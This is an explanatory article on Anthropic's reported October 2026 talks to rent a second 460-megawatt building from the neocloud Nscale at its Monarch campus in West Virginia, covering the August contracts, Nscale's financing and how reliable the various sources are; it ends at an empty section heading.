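# Anthropic's October 2026 talks with Nscale on a second $45 billion computing deal

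## Anthropic, Nscale and the business of renting AI computing

On 19 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, was in talks to rent about $45 billion worth of computing from Nscale, a London company that builds data centres. Reuters at first only relayed Bloomberg's report, in a story KSL published as *Anthropic, Nscale in talks for new $45 billion AI cloud computing deal*. Later that day Reuters had its own source, whom Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026) cites. The computers would be in a second building at Monarch, a campus Nscale is developing in West Virginia. Anthropic had already signed a deal for about the same amount of computing there in August.

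### Why Anthropic rents

Anthropic needs computers to train Claude and to run it. Training builds a model by processing huge amounts of data for weeks or months. Using the trained model to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference, takes more computing as the number of customers grows. In *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*, Hsiao (2026) connected the August deal to this growth, saying that AI companies have to secure large-scale infrastructure as their services expand.

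Anthropic would rent computing capacity rather than build it mostly because of time and money. A company that builds its own data centre must find land, wait for a power connection and pay for the chips before it can use any of them. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale still needs at least $30 billion for the campus where it is to serve Anthropic. Renting leaves Nscale to raise that money and lets Anthropic spread its own payments over the life of the contract, which is six years for the August deal. In return, Anthropic depends on Nscale's schedule, and the rent has to cover Nscale's borrowing costs and profit.

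Nscale (2026) made a similar case from the seller's side when it raised money in March, arguing that demand is plentiful and that the difficulty of getting capacity running holds the market back. It had a strong incentive to say so, because it was asking investors for $2 billion to build capacity. Demand for this particular capacity was less consistent, since Microsoft and Google had both passed on it before Anthropic signed, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026).

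### Nscale and its owners

Nscale is a neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out large clusters of AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda are also neoclouds. Amazon and Microsoft run general clouds that also offer storage, databases and ordinary business computing. Nscale prefers to call itself a "hyperscaler", a word that usually means the largest cloud companies.

Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* dates Nscale's incorporation to 29 May 2024 and traces the company to Arkon Energy, which Josh Payne, now Nscale's chief executive, had founded with Nathan Townsend. Arkon was an Australian cryptocurrency miner that ran warehouses of computers day and night on cheap electricity, with sites in Ohio and Norway. In December 2023 Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million to triple its American capacity and start an AI cloud service from the Norwegian site. In February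 2024 Arkon tried to list on the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company. Nscale split off from Arkon before Arkon abandoned that plan in November. Mining machines are no use for training a language model, but a mining site's power connection can be used for AI computing, and the connection is often the slow part of setting up a site.

A reorganisation in May 2026 reunited Nscale with Arkon, the business it came out of, by putting a new parent, Nscale Limited, above both Arkon and Nscale's existing holding company. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) describes the change, drawing on the prospectus that Nscale must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the public. British ministers have promoted Nscale as a home-grown success, but Computer Weekly questioned that description because most of the directors then lived in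 the United States and most of the finished data centres were in Norway.

Two of Nscale's backers matter for Monarch. One is Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, which led a $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025 and put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). If that investment bought the entire stake, the price implies a valuation of about $3.1 billion. In March 2026, less than six months later, Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led a further $2 billion round at a valuation of $14.6 billion, nearly five times that estimate. Aker's chief executive sits on Nscale's board. Nscale has become Aker's second-largest holding, and a regulatory notice from Aker confirmed the August contract without naming the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind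 Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

The other backer is Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Nvidia took part in both rounds and has since committed $2 billion of convertible financing, which can later turn into shares. After the listing, it will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares. Nvidia is therefore Nscale's part-owner, funder and chip supplier, and some of the money it puts in can come back to it as payment for chips. These ties don't guarantee Nscale a supply of chips. In the filing that Dina describes, Nscale wrote that Nvidia has no duty to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access".

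### From an empty site to the first rent

A neocloud pays nearly all the cost of a building before it collects any rent, so the order of events matters.

A neocloud begins by securing land and power. Nscale agreed in March 2026 to buy the company that owned the Monarch site, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. At this stage the neocloud bears almost all the risk, because without electricity it is left with land and no working data centre. Nscale had a similar problem in Britain, where Microsoft pulled out of a flagship data centre after delays to the power connection pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s.

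The neocloud next needs a customer, preferably a large one and preferably before construction. Microsoft was the first candidate at Monarch, with a March plan for 1.35 gigawatts, SiliconANGLE reported. Such plans are often letters of intent, which are usually not binding. A signed contract shifts some of the risk, because the neocloud then has to deliver and the customer has to plan around computers that may arrive late or never. The customer's money is at less risk than its plans. Anthropic's payments under the August contracts depend on delivery and service availability, and one of the agreements also requires acceptance, the customer's confirmation that the capacity works as agreed, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).

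Once it has the contract, the neocloud seeks loans, and it can offer the future rent and the chips as security. Nscale arranged a loan of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, to pay for Nvidia systems. The borrower is a separate company that exists for that site. Nscale also borrowed $1.4 billion against GPUs for several clusters in Europe. In both cases the borrower draws the committed sum in instalments as the bills come in. Lending to a separate site company usually limits the lender's claim to that one project, unless the parent adds a guarantee, so the lender has to rely more on the tenant and the building than on the group. Shareholders still take losses before the lender does. Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic building at Monarch when it filed its prospectus in September.

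The neocloud then buys the chips, usually its largest expense. Nvidia is paid whether or not the tenant stays, though as an investor it would also lose money if the neocloud failed. The neocloud is left with machines that lose value whenever a better generation comes out.

During installation, a late transformer or a cooling fault can keep finished work from being used while interest builds up. Anthropic may also be able to end its August agreement if Nscale falls short on financing or falls behind schedule, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

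The rent begins only when the service runs, and from then on the neocloud's main worry is whether its tenant can pay. Nscale has few tenants. According to Rijo, its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic were together worth up to $88.4 billion out of a total of $103.4 billion at the end of August, or about 85%. The customer also takes a risk by signing for six years, since newer chips may do the same work for less money long before the contract ends. When it does end, the neocloud has to rent out six-year-old machines at whatever price it can get.

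### Megawatts, chips and contract value

The industry measures a data centre in megawatts, the electrical power that the site can supply, because power limits how many chips can run there. The measure is imprecise because some figures cover only the computers, such as the roughly 275 megawatts of "IT load" that Nscale gives for the Texas campus, while others may include cooling, and sources do not always specify which.

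A capacity figure can also include capacity that is not in use. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reported that Nscale had 831 megawatts of capacity and about 25,000 running chips. That works out to 33 kilowatts per chip, many times what any such chip draws, so most of that capacity cannot have been powering running chips.

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units, which do many simple calculations at the same time. This suits the arithmetic inside AI models, and most models are trained and run on GPUs. Nvidia releases them in generations, and Vera Rubin, the generation Nscale plans to install at Monarch, follows Blackwell. Buyers get whole systems, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work together as one machine. When its contracts stood at $51 billion, Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract, of which fewer than one in eleven was running. Vera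 Rubin GPUs made up 194,000 of the total, enough to fill about 2,700 NVL72 systems.

Total contract value is the sum that a customer may pay over the life of a contract. A deal counts in full on the day both sides sign, which can be years before the service starts. Nscale reports one figure for "active" contracts, which are already in service, and another for "active and contracted", which adds those it has signed but not yet delivered. On 12 November 2026 the first figure was about $6.4 billion and the second $105.8 billion, so about 94% of the total was for services that had not started.

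An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. A neocloud signs a contract on 1 January 2027 to rent out 10 megawatts of computing for six years, at $150 million a year. Its total contract value rises by $900 million that day, before construction has begun. It borrows $400 million at 10% interest and plans to open the site on 1 July 2028.

| Year | Value of the signed contract | State of the building | Revenue in the year |
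|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $900 million | Under construction | None |
| 2028 | $900 million | Running from 1 July | $75 million |
| 2029 | $900 million | Running all year | $150 million |

If the power connection comes six months late, the company earns no revenue in 2028. If it has drawn the whole loan, it also owes $20 million of interest for those months, with no rent to pay it from. The contract value is still $900 million. But if the contract lets the customer leave when service has not begun by the end of February 2029, two more months of delay would allow the customer to cancel, and the company would still owe the $400 million it borrowed.

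### Timeline, March to December 2026

- 9 March: Nscale raises $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion.
- March: Nscale agrees to buy the owner of the Monarch site, and Microsoft plans to take 1.35 gigawatts there.
- 4–5 May: Nscale reorganises under its new parent company, Nscale Limited.
- 26 August: News breaks of Anthropic's first Monarch deal, for six years and about 460 megawatts, as in Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*.
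- 4 September: The Next Web reports that Nscale is seeking up to $3.5 billion from Nvidia and the investment firm Third Point.
- 18 September: Nscale (2026) announces that it has filed to sell shares to the public.
- By 19 October: Microsoft cancels its British project with Nscale, which could endanger the share sale, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*.
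- 19 October: Bloomberg and Reuters report the talks on a second Monarch building.
- 27 October: Anthropic's commitments to Nscale come to light in its own new prospectus, as reported by Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*.
- 10 November: Nscale is considering a delay of its listing to 2027, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters could not verify, in Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026).
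- 12 November: Nscale files an amended prospectus.
- 3 December: New reports put the listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, according to Eastmoney.

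## What was reported in October 2026 and what has happened since

The first reports of a second Monarch deal all relied on unnamed sources. In November, Nscale confirmed in its amended prospectus that it was negotiating with Anthropic over the building. The two companies had not signed a deal by 12 November and had until about 28 November to negotiate.

### Who reported the talks

Bloomberg attributed its story to people familiar with the negotiations, so it had at least two sources. Reuters wrote in the first version of its own story, which KSL posted that afternoon, that it could not independently verify Bloomberg's report and that neither company had immediately responded to requests for comment.

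In the later version, which Slashdot quotes, a "person familiar with the matter" told Reuters about the deal's value, the second building, its 460 megawatts and the Nvidia chips it would use, so Reuters no longer relied on Bloomberg for these details.

CNBC had reported the talks by 20 October, also citing one person familiar with them. According to EconoTimes, which summarised CNBC's report, Anthropic declined to comment and CNBC had asked Nscale for a response. Neither company had announced a second agreement by then. Their silence means little, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and American securities rules restrict what companies can say during that process.

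Reports from three outlets with their own sources are better evidence than a report from one, but the three may not be independent. Reuters and CNBC each had a single source, and either person could have already spoken to Bloomberg.

It is also unclear which side the sources were on. Nscale stood to benefit from the publicity. *英伟达支持的Nscale IPO前景获提振*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the talks could help Nscale's planned listing. It reports that Nscale wanted to list at a valuation of about $30 billion, while some investors were urging it to accept $16 billion to $19 billion. A source close to Nscale would therefore have had a reason to make a signing sound near. This casts more doubt on the reported timing than on the talks themselves, which Nscale later confirmed.

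The accounts of Bloomberg's reporting also differ on which company investors had urged to lower its valuation target. It was Anthropic in KSL's text and Nscale in 杨's. Both could be true, since both companies were planning to list, but Reuters may have mixed up the two names in a quickly published story.

### The reported terms

The table below shows which terms each outlet reported. It relies on KSL and 杨 for Bloomberg's report, the passage in Slashdot for Reuters's and the summary in EconoTimes for CNBC's, so "Not mentioned" may only mean that the passage or summary left the point out.

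| Reported term | Bloomberg | Reuters' own source | CNBC's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of about $45 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second building at Monarch | Yes | Yes | A data centre at the site of the August deal |
| 460 megawatts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| First claim on a third building | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Signing possible within days | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
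| No final decision yet | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three outlets wrote that the deal "could be worth" about $45 billion, which is probably a maximum. The press also put the August deal at $45 billion, and Nscale's filing then valued it at up to about $44.6 billion, with payments depending on what Nscale delivers. If the new contract works the same way, Anthropic could pay much less than $45 billion.

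The value and capacity are almost the same as in August. The simplest explanation is that the companies were negotiating over a near copy of the first building, though no outlet reported that the contract would be a copy.

The two buildings are similar and easy to confuse. At the end of October, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a 460-megawatt building at Monarch that Anthropic plans to use. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) makes clear that this was the first building, so the guarantee would not pay for the second. On 31 October, twelve days after Bloomberg's story, Dina also wrote that the companies were still in talks about the second deal.

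According to 杨, Bloomberg's sources said that an agreement could come as early as the next few days, that the details could still change and that nobody had made a final decision. Nscale and Anthropic had still not signed 24 days later. That makes the sources look optimistic but not wrong, since they gave only the earliest possible date.

### What the reports left out

None of these accounts gives the length of the contract, so the yearly cost is unknown. Over six years, the length of the August deal, $45 billion comes to $7.5 billion a year. Over ten years, it comes to $4.5 billion a year, which Anthropic would find much easier to pay, but the company would be tied to the same machines for four more years.

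The start date is also missing. It would help outsiders judge whether the plan is realistic, because they could compare it with the time needed to build and power the site.

The outlets did not report under what conditions Anthropic could cancel. Under the August contracts, it may be able to cancel if Nscale is late or fails to raise the money. If the new contract has similar terms, signing it would not firmly commit Anthropic to spending the full $45 billion.

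The reports also omitted the number of GPUs and any unit price, such as the cost of one GPU for one hour. Outsiders can therefore divide the total price only by the 460 megawatts, and it's unclear from the reports whether that figure includes cooling.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic would have to pay if it needed less computing than it expected. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) reports that Nscale describes its customer contracts as "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Under a contract of that kind, Anthropic would have to pay even if demand for Claude fell short. But the reports don't separate a guaranteed minimum from sums that Anthropic might pay only if it took more capacity.

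### Anthropic's rights to the second and third buildings

The talks began after Anthropic used an existing right to seek more capacity in the second building, which Nscale's amended prospectus calls Building 2. Anthropic used the right on 29 September, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). ServerNews, a Russian trade site, took its account of the prospectus from the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The companies then had 60 days to negotiate in good faith, which generally means that each side has to make a genuine effort to reach a deal, but neither has to accept terms it dislikes.

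The talks were already 20 days old when Bloomberg reported them. Anthropic had taken the formal first step, which is easy to miss in the October stories. Reuters described Nscale as "seeking another major deal", which suggests that Nscale was pursuing Anthropic.

Anthropic's use of the right is better evidence of its interest than an unnamed person's word, but it does not prove that Anthropic meant to sign. Using the right kept the building available to Anthropic for two months, and nothing in ServerNews' account suggests that Anthropic had to pay for this. A company that was only fairly sure it needed the capacity might have done the same.

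The prospectus is also a stronger source than the October reports because Nscale can face legal claims over false statements in it. But it supports only part of what they said. ServerNews mentions the talks and the deadlines but no price, capacity or type of chip for Building 2. The evidence for those details is still what unnamed people told Bloomberg, Reuters and CNBC.

Anthropic's right to Building 3 is less clear, because the sources describe it differently. KSL's text calls it a right of first refusal, which in the strict sense would let Anthropic take the building on terms that Nscale was ready to give someone else. 杨 uses a Chinese term that means a right to negotiate first.

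If another AI company offered Nscale $50 billion for Building 3, a right of first refusal would let Anthropic take the building at that price. A right to negotiate first would let Anthropic talk to Nscale before anyone else, but if those talks failed, Nscale could accept the other company's offer without going back to Anthropic.

The procedure that ServerNews describes looks more like a right to negotiate first, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a rival's offer. Anthropic can use its right to Building 3 within 15 working days of signing for Building 2, and the companies then have another 60 days to negotiate. The contract could also let Anthropic match a rival's offer, but ServerNews does not mention this.

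On this account, Anthropic can claim Building 3 only within the 15 working days after it signs for Building 2. If the companies had signed on 28 November, for example, Anthropic would have had until about 18 December to make its claim, and the talks could then have run until the middle of February 2027. If they never sign for Building 2, Anthropic could still ask for Building 3, but it would apparently have no special claim to it.

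### Checking Nscale's contract totals

Nscale's active and contracted total counts deals from the day they are signed, so it can be used to check whether the companies had signed by mid-November. Nscale and Anthropic signed their first contracts on 25 August, and the 31 August total included them even though they were unfinanced. A contract for Building 2 should have raised the total just as quickly.

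EconoTimes reported the August figures, and Dina and ServerNews reported the figures in the November prospectus. The last column shows the August figures plus a contract for $45 billion and 460 megawatts.

| | 31 August | 12 November | 31 August plus the reported deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and contracted value | $103.4 billion | $105.8 billion | $148.4 billion |
| Part already in service | $2.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
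| Part signed but not in service | $100.8 billion | $99.4 billion | $145.8 billion |
| Active and contracted capacity | 1.37 gigawatts | 1.37 gigawatts | 1.83 gigawatts |

The total rose by $2.4 billion, about 5% of the reported deal, and the capacity did not rise. The value of contracts in service grew by $3.8 billion. Nscale had opened two data centres and started about 25,000 more GPUs since its previous prospectus, so much of that growth probably came from older contracts that had entered service.

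The November total could in principle include a new $45 billion contract if Nscale had lost about $42.6 billion of other business in the same ten weeks. Microsoft was the only other customer large enough to account for that loss. Its contracts were worth up to about $43.8 billion at the end of August, so Nscale would have had to lose nearly all of them. Microsoft did pull out of Nscale's British project in October, so the possibility is worth checking.

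The rest of the prospectus shows that Anthropic had not signed the second deal. Nscale was still describing the talks as unfinished, and Dina reports that it still put Anthropic's contracts at up to about $44.6 billion, the same as in September. A second deal would have roughly doubled that figure. The unchanged figure also makes it unlikely that Anthropic had signed for a first part of Building 2 and left the rest for later.

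Nscale and Anthropic had therefore almost certainly not signed a $45 billion contract by 12 November. They could still have signed a letter of intent, which Nscale's total is not meant to include. Microsoft's March plan for Monarch was a letter of intent, 杨 writes, and Microsoft withdrew in the summer.

The totals do not show how close the companies were to a deal. The figure would have been $105.8 billion whether they had agreed on every term and only had to sign, or had stopped talking. Nor does it depend on whether the obstacle was the price, Nscale's financing or the time it takes to write a long contract.

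### After 12 November

If the 60 days ran from 29 September and included weekends, they ended on 28 November, and the companies had 16 days left when Nscale filed the amended prospectus. Weekends seem likely to count because the deadline for Building 3 is specifically in working days.

It is unclear whether Anthropic and Nscale signed, extended the talks or let the 60 days run out. If they missed the deadline, they could still agree to keep negotiating, but Anthropic might lose its special position, and Nscale might then be free to offer Building 2 to someone else. ServerNews does not describe what happens if the 60 days pass without an agreement.

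News about Nscale in early December did not settle whether there was a second deal. Eastmoney still put the Anthropic contract at $44.6 billion in its headline about the delayed share sale. That would be expected if there were no second deal, but the headline was about trouble financing the first one, so it is weak evidence either way.

A signed deal would probably become public through Nscale's next prospectus. The November version left the price range and number of shares blank, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026), so Nscale has to file at least one more before it can sell shares. If the sale doesn't happen until March 2027, that document could be months away. Aker, whose notice confirmed the August contract, might disclose a deal sooner.

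## The four contracts signed in August 2026

Anthropic and Nscale have disclosed contracts only for Monarch's first building, so these are the best guide to a possible deal for Building 2. The companies signed them on 25 August, apparently as four separate agreements, and the news was public the next day.

### How the deal became public

Bloomberg reported the deal on 26 August, and other outlets soon followed with their own sources. According to ITPro's *Reports*, CNBC's sources at the companies described a six-year deal for 460 megawatts. Anthropic did not reply to ITPro's request for comment, and an Nscale spokesperson could not confirm the details.

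Aker confirmed the contract in a regulatory notice, which gave its value as roughly $45 billion but did not name the customer. Data Centre Review sensibly concluded that the contract was certain but the customer's identity was still unconfirmed. Aker owns about 23.9% of Nscale, according to *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, and companies listed in Oslo have to disclose news that is likely to move their share price.

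Nscale named Anthropic as the customer in its prospectus of 18 September. Rijo describes the deal in that filing as "a series of agreements" worth up to $44.6 billion. According to Resvoll, Anthropic described extensive commitments to Nscale in its own prospectus, published in October.

The August leaks put the deal at $45 billion, within 1% of the figure in the filing. That is some reason to trust the $45 billion that sources gave in October for the second building, although that contract was still unfinished, while the August sources were describing a signed one.

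### The main terms

The August contracts cover the first of three planned buildings. Nscale is to fill it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and have it running by late 2027, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. If the contracts' six-year term begins then, it will end in late 2033.

Microsoft's contracts with Nscale also run until 2033, according to 李's article *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, which is based on Bloomberg's reading of the prospectus. The two customers that account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value could therefore both be free to leave in the same year. A second Anthropic contract that started later would spread this risk a little.

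Spread evenly over six years, $44.6 billion comes to about $7.4 billion a year, or $620 million a month. Nscale's 2025 revenue was $33 million. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that Nscale has told investors its signed contracts could bring in about $18.1 billion of revenue and $13.6 billion of adjusted profit a year. Anthropic's rent for one building would be about 41% of that revenue. Nscale called these figures illustrative, and they are based on the assumption that it and its customers carry out every signed contract in full.

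### What Anthropic pays for

The conditions on Anthropic's payments (delivery, availability and, in one of the agreements, acceptance) each put a different risk on Nscale.

Anthropic is renting computing, so Nscale has to deliver working computers. A finished building with power but no chips would presumably earn Nscale nothing. A late shipment of chips from Nvidia would then lose Nscale rent, even if Nscale had done everything else on time.

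Acceptance matters because a cluster can be switched on well before it is usable. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs at once, and one faulty chip or cable can stall all of them. Engineers may need weeks to find such faults. If Anthropic doesn't have to pay until the cluster passes agreed tests, Nscale bears the cost of those weeks. Contracts of this kind usually define the tests and set a time limit for them, because otherwise the customer could avoid paying by never being satisfied.

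It is unclear which agreement has the acceptance condition. If the condition is in the agreement for the main cluster, nearly all of the $44.6 billion depends on Anthropic's approval. If it covers only a small part of the equipment, it hardly matters. Some of the other agreements may have nothing to test, for example if they deal with Anthropic's rights to the other two buildings.

The exact date when rent starts is also unclear. Nscale is unlikely to install all of a building's machines at once, so the contract has to settle whether Anthropic pays for each batch as it arrives or only once the building is complete. If a tenth of the systems were ready in December 2027 and Anthropic paid by the batch, Nscale would collect about $62 million a month from then on, which would help it pay interest while it installed the rest. Otherwise, it would collect nothing until the last systems worked. Anthropic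 could probably use a tenth of the building well for answering users' questions, since that work splits up easily, but a tenth would be much less useful for a training run planned for the whole cluster.

Once the service is running, Nscale has to meet standards for continuous supply that 李 describes as strict. Customers usually enforce such standards through credits, which are deductions from the bill for hours when the service falls below the promised level. If the August contracts work this way and the rent falls in proportion, every 1% of service Nscale fails to provide would cost it about $74 million a year. Many contracts deduct more than a proportional amount, because an interruption can ruin more work than its length suggests.

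Nscale's contracts are take-or-pay, so none of these conditions depends on how much Anthropic uses the computers. Nscale bears the risk that the building is late or unreliable, and Anthropic bears the risk of having ordered too much.

### Who can end the contracts

Anthropic appears to be able to end the agreement in several situations, all involving a failure by Nscale. According to 李, the agreement sets milestones and supply standards, and missing either could lead to termination. Eastmoney reports that failing to raise the money could too. 证券时报 likewise reports that some of Nscale's large contracts have financing conditions and could end if the money comes too slowly, though it does not name the customers.

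A milestone is a stage of the work with a deadline, such as connecting the power or installing the first systems. Milestones let a customer act on delays early. Without them, Anthropic might have to wait until the end of 2027 to establish that Nscale was late, even if the site had obviously been behind schedule for a year.

The financing condition could take effect even earlier, before construction falls behind. It also creates a circular problem for Nscale, which had no committed financing for the building in September. Lenders want a firm contract before they lend, but this contract is less firm until they have lent. Companies often avoid this problem by making the loans and the customer's obligations binding at about the same time, which takes a lot of negotiation.

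The reports do not specify who can terminate the contracts. Presumably Anthropic can in most cases, since the triggers are things that Nscale might fail to do. But a financing condition can also protect Nscale from owing a building it cannot pay for. If Nscale can also withdraw for lack of financing, Anthropic's claim to the capacity is weaker than it looks. None of the reports mentions a right for Anthropic to terminate just because it no longer wants the computers, and such a right would make little sense in a take-or-pay contract.

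Anthropic might not use its right to cancel even if Nscale were badly late. If computing were still scarce, Anthropic would have nothing to replace the lost capacity, so it would do better to wait, perhaps after using the threat of cancellation to get a lower rent. If newer chips had made computing cheap, Anthropic would have good reason to cancel and rent elsewhere, and Nscale would have to look for a new tenant when tenants were hardest to find. The right to cancel is therefore a greater danger to Nscale than the chance of a delay alone would suggest.

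### What a year's delay would cost

The words "up to" cover all of these possibilities. Before the prospectus came out, The Energy Mag pointed out that Nscale had not disclosed how much of its contract value depended on construction milestones, available capacity or other conditions. The full value of Anthropic's contracts seems to depend on such conditions.

To illustrate how far the total could fall, suppose that the service is due on 1 January 2028, that the $44.6 billion is divided into equal monthly payments over six years, and that Anthropic pays only for working capacity. The $44.6 billion and the six years come from the reported terms, and the rest is assumed.

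| What happens | Rent in 2028 | Rent over the whole contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everything arrives on time | $7.4 billion | $44.6 billion |
| Everything is a year late, and the six years start on delivery | None | $44.6 billion, ending in 2034 |
| Everything is a year late, and the contract still ends in 2033 | None | $37.2 billion |
| Half the capacity is a year late, and the contract still ends in 2033 | $3.7 billion | $40.9 billion |
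| Anthropic cancels in 2028 before any delivery | None | None |

The cost to Nscale of a year's delay depends heavily on whether the six years start on delivery or end on a fixed date. With a fixed end date, Nscale would permanently lose $7.4 billion. If the six years start on delivery, it would eventually collect everything, but an investor who discounts future money at 10% a year would value the delayed payments about 9% lower. Nscale would also owe interest in the meantime. It still has at least $30 billion to raise, and if it had borrowed all of that before the delay, each percentage point of interest would cost it $300 million over the year.

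Anthropic would pay no rent during the delay, but it would lack 460 megawatts it had planned to use. It might have to rent replacement capacity at short notice and at a higher price. Some contracts make the supplier pay compensation for this, though none of the reports mentions any here. If the six-year term started on delivery, it would run until the end of 2034, and Anthropic would still be renting machines chosen for a 2027 opening, probably at a price set in 2026. It would have good reason to ask for a fixed end date, or for a lower rent if Nscale were late.

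The phrase "up to" fits both versions equally well. The contract could have a fixed end date, with every late month reducing the total, or it could guarantee the full six years, with only interruptions to the service reducing the rent.

### Why the building was available

Nscale lined up another company for Monarch before Anthropic. On 17 March, Nscale (2026) announced that it had signed a letter of intent with Microsoft. In the headline, Nscale described a collaboration "to Deliver 1.35GW" of Nvidia systems, but in the summary it put the letter of intent at "up to 1.35GW". Delivery was to come in stages from late 2027, about when Anthropic's service is now due to start.

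The entire three-building campus has a capacity of 1.35 gigawatts, according to Channel Insider, so Microsoft's plan would have filled it. Anthropic has contracted for about a third of that. No other customer has taken the rest, so Buildings 2 and 3 are still available.

Microsoft withdrew during the summer after a review of its data-centre portfolio, TechFeed reports, and Google turned down the same capacity after examining its capital-spending plans. Both explanations come from a single report by the news site Semafor, which reached TechFeed through The Next Web, and neither is a public statement by the company concerned.

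The explanation for Microsoft's decision covers how it decided more than why. Its review could have found that it had ordered too much computing overall, in which case Anthropic could learn nothing about Monarch from the decision. Or Microsoft could have judged Monarch one of its weaker sites, which would be a warning. The reason given for Google sounds more like a limit on spending, but Google would still have had to choose which new projects to drop, so its decision could also reflect a judgment about Monarch.

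When OpenAI left Nscale projects in Norway and Britain in April, Microsoft took over the Norwegian one and Google planned to take OpenAI's place in the British one, according to 李. This makes it less likely that the two companies turned down Monarch because they distrusted Nscale. They may still have had doubts about the site, where Nscale plans to generate the power itself. Microsoft later withdrew from Nscale's British data centre after delays to the power connection, which shows that it will leave a project over problems with power.

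Microsoft's exit probably strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations. Rijo notes that Nscale had submitted another confidential draft of its prospectus in August, and it filed publicly 24 days after signing with Anthropic. Without Anthropic, Nscale's contract total at the end of August would have been $58.8 billion instead of $103.4 billion, with Microsoft accounting for about three quarters of it. Nscale would have had to ask investors for money soon after its main customer had left its flagship campus empty. A company in that position is likely to accept demanding terms, which may be how Anthropic got its cancellation rights and its early claim to the other buildings. But Anthropic needed computing, so Nscale had some leverage too.

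### What a second contract might share

The companies have not published terms for Building 2, so any comparison is inference.

The second contract is probably as long as the first, since the reported price and capacity barely differ from those in August. If it ran for only five years, Anthropic would pay $9 billion a year, over 20% more than for the first building. That is possible if prices have risen, but it would be quite a coincidence for the total to come out the same.

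Anthropic would probably also insist on paying only for computing that works. It has somewhat less reason to trust Nscale's schedule than it had in August, because Nscale has not yet delivered anything at Monarch and would have to raise money for two buildings and construct them at around the same time. For the same reason, a second contract would probably include milestones and a financing condition.

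The cancellation rights are harder to predict. Nscale's lenders would want Anthropic to have fewer, and Nscale might offer a lower rent or a guarantee from a stronger company in exchange. Anthropic might well want more, since it would be committing about $90 billion to a single site. It no longer has the advantage of negotiating with a company that has just lost its only prospective tenant, but Nscale's share sale has slipped into 2027, and a second contract would help revive it.

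The start date would almost certainly differ unless Nscale can finish both buildings at once. A later start could also change the hardware, since Nvidia might be selling a newer generation by then, although the October reports still specified Vera Rubin.

A second contract would also raise the question of whether a failure at one building should let Anthropic end its contract for the other. Anthropic would have a strong case for linking the contracts if it planned to use the two buildings as one cluster, or if both relied on the same power plant. Nscale would want to keep the contracts separate. It has borrowed through separate companies for individual sites before, and a lender to Building 2 would be reluctant to bear the risk that Building 1 opens late.

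## The Monarch campus and its second building

The two buildings would share a campus and a power plant, so Building 2 depends on much of the work that Nscale has to finish for Building 1. The campus covers about 2,250 acres (nine square kilometres) near Point Pleasant in Mason County, a rural West Virginia county of about 27,000 people.

### How Nscale got the site

The Monarch project is older than Nscale. American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), which owned the site until Nscale bought it, says work began in 2021, when the Texas developer Fidelis New Energy took on the project. Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus* describes the first public plan, from August 2023, as one gigawatt of hydrogen-powered data centres. State officials approved the project that year, according to Adams's *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands*.

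The developers later switched from hydrogen to natural gas. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026), Fidelis and the investment firm 8090 Industries launched AIPCorp in January 2026 to develop the campus, and AIPCorp announced its sale to Nscale in March. 8090 was investing in Nscale while also selling it the site, so its support for Nscale is not an independent judgment on Monarch.

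In EdgeIR's *Nscale moves into power with AIPCorp deal*, Nscale's chief executive, Payne, says that much of the demand for AI computing is in the United States and that the company should build there. Power was probably just as important, because the purchase gave Nscale a site where it could generate its own electricity. Nscale (2026) announced a new division for that work, Nscale Energy & Power, on the same day.

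### Where the second building fits

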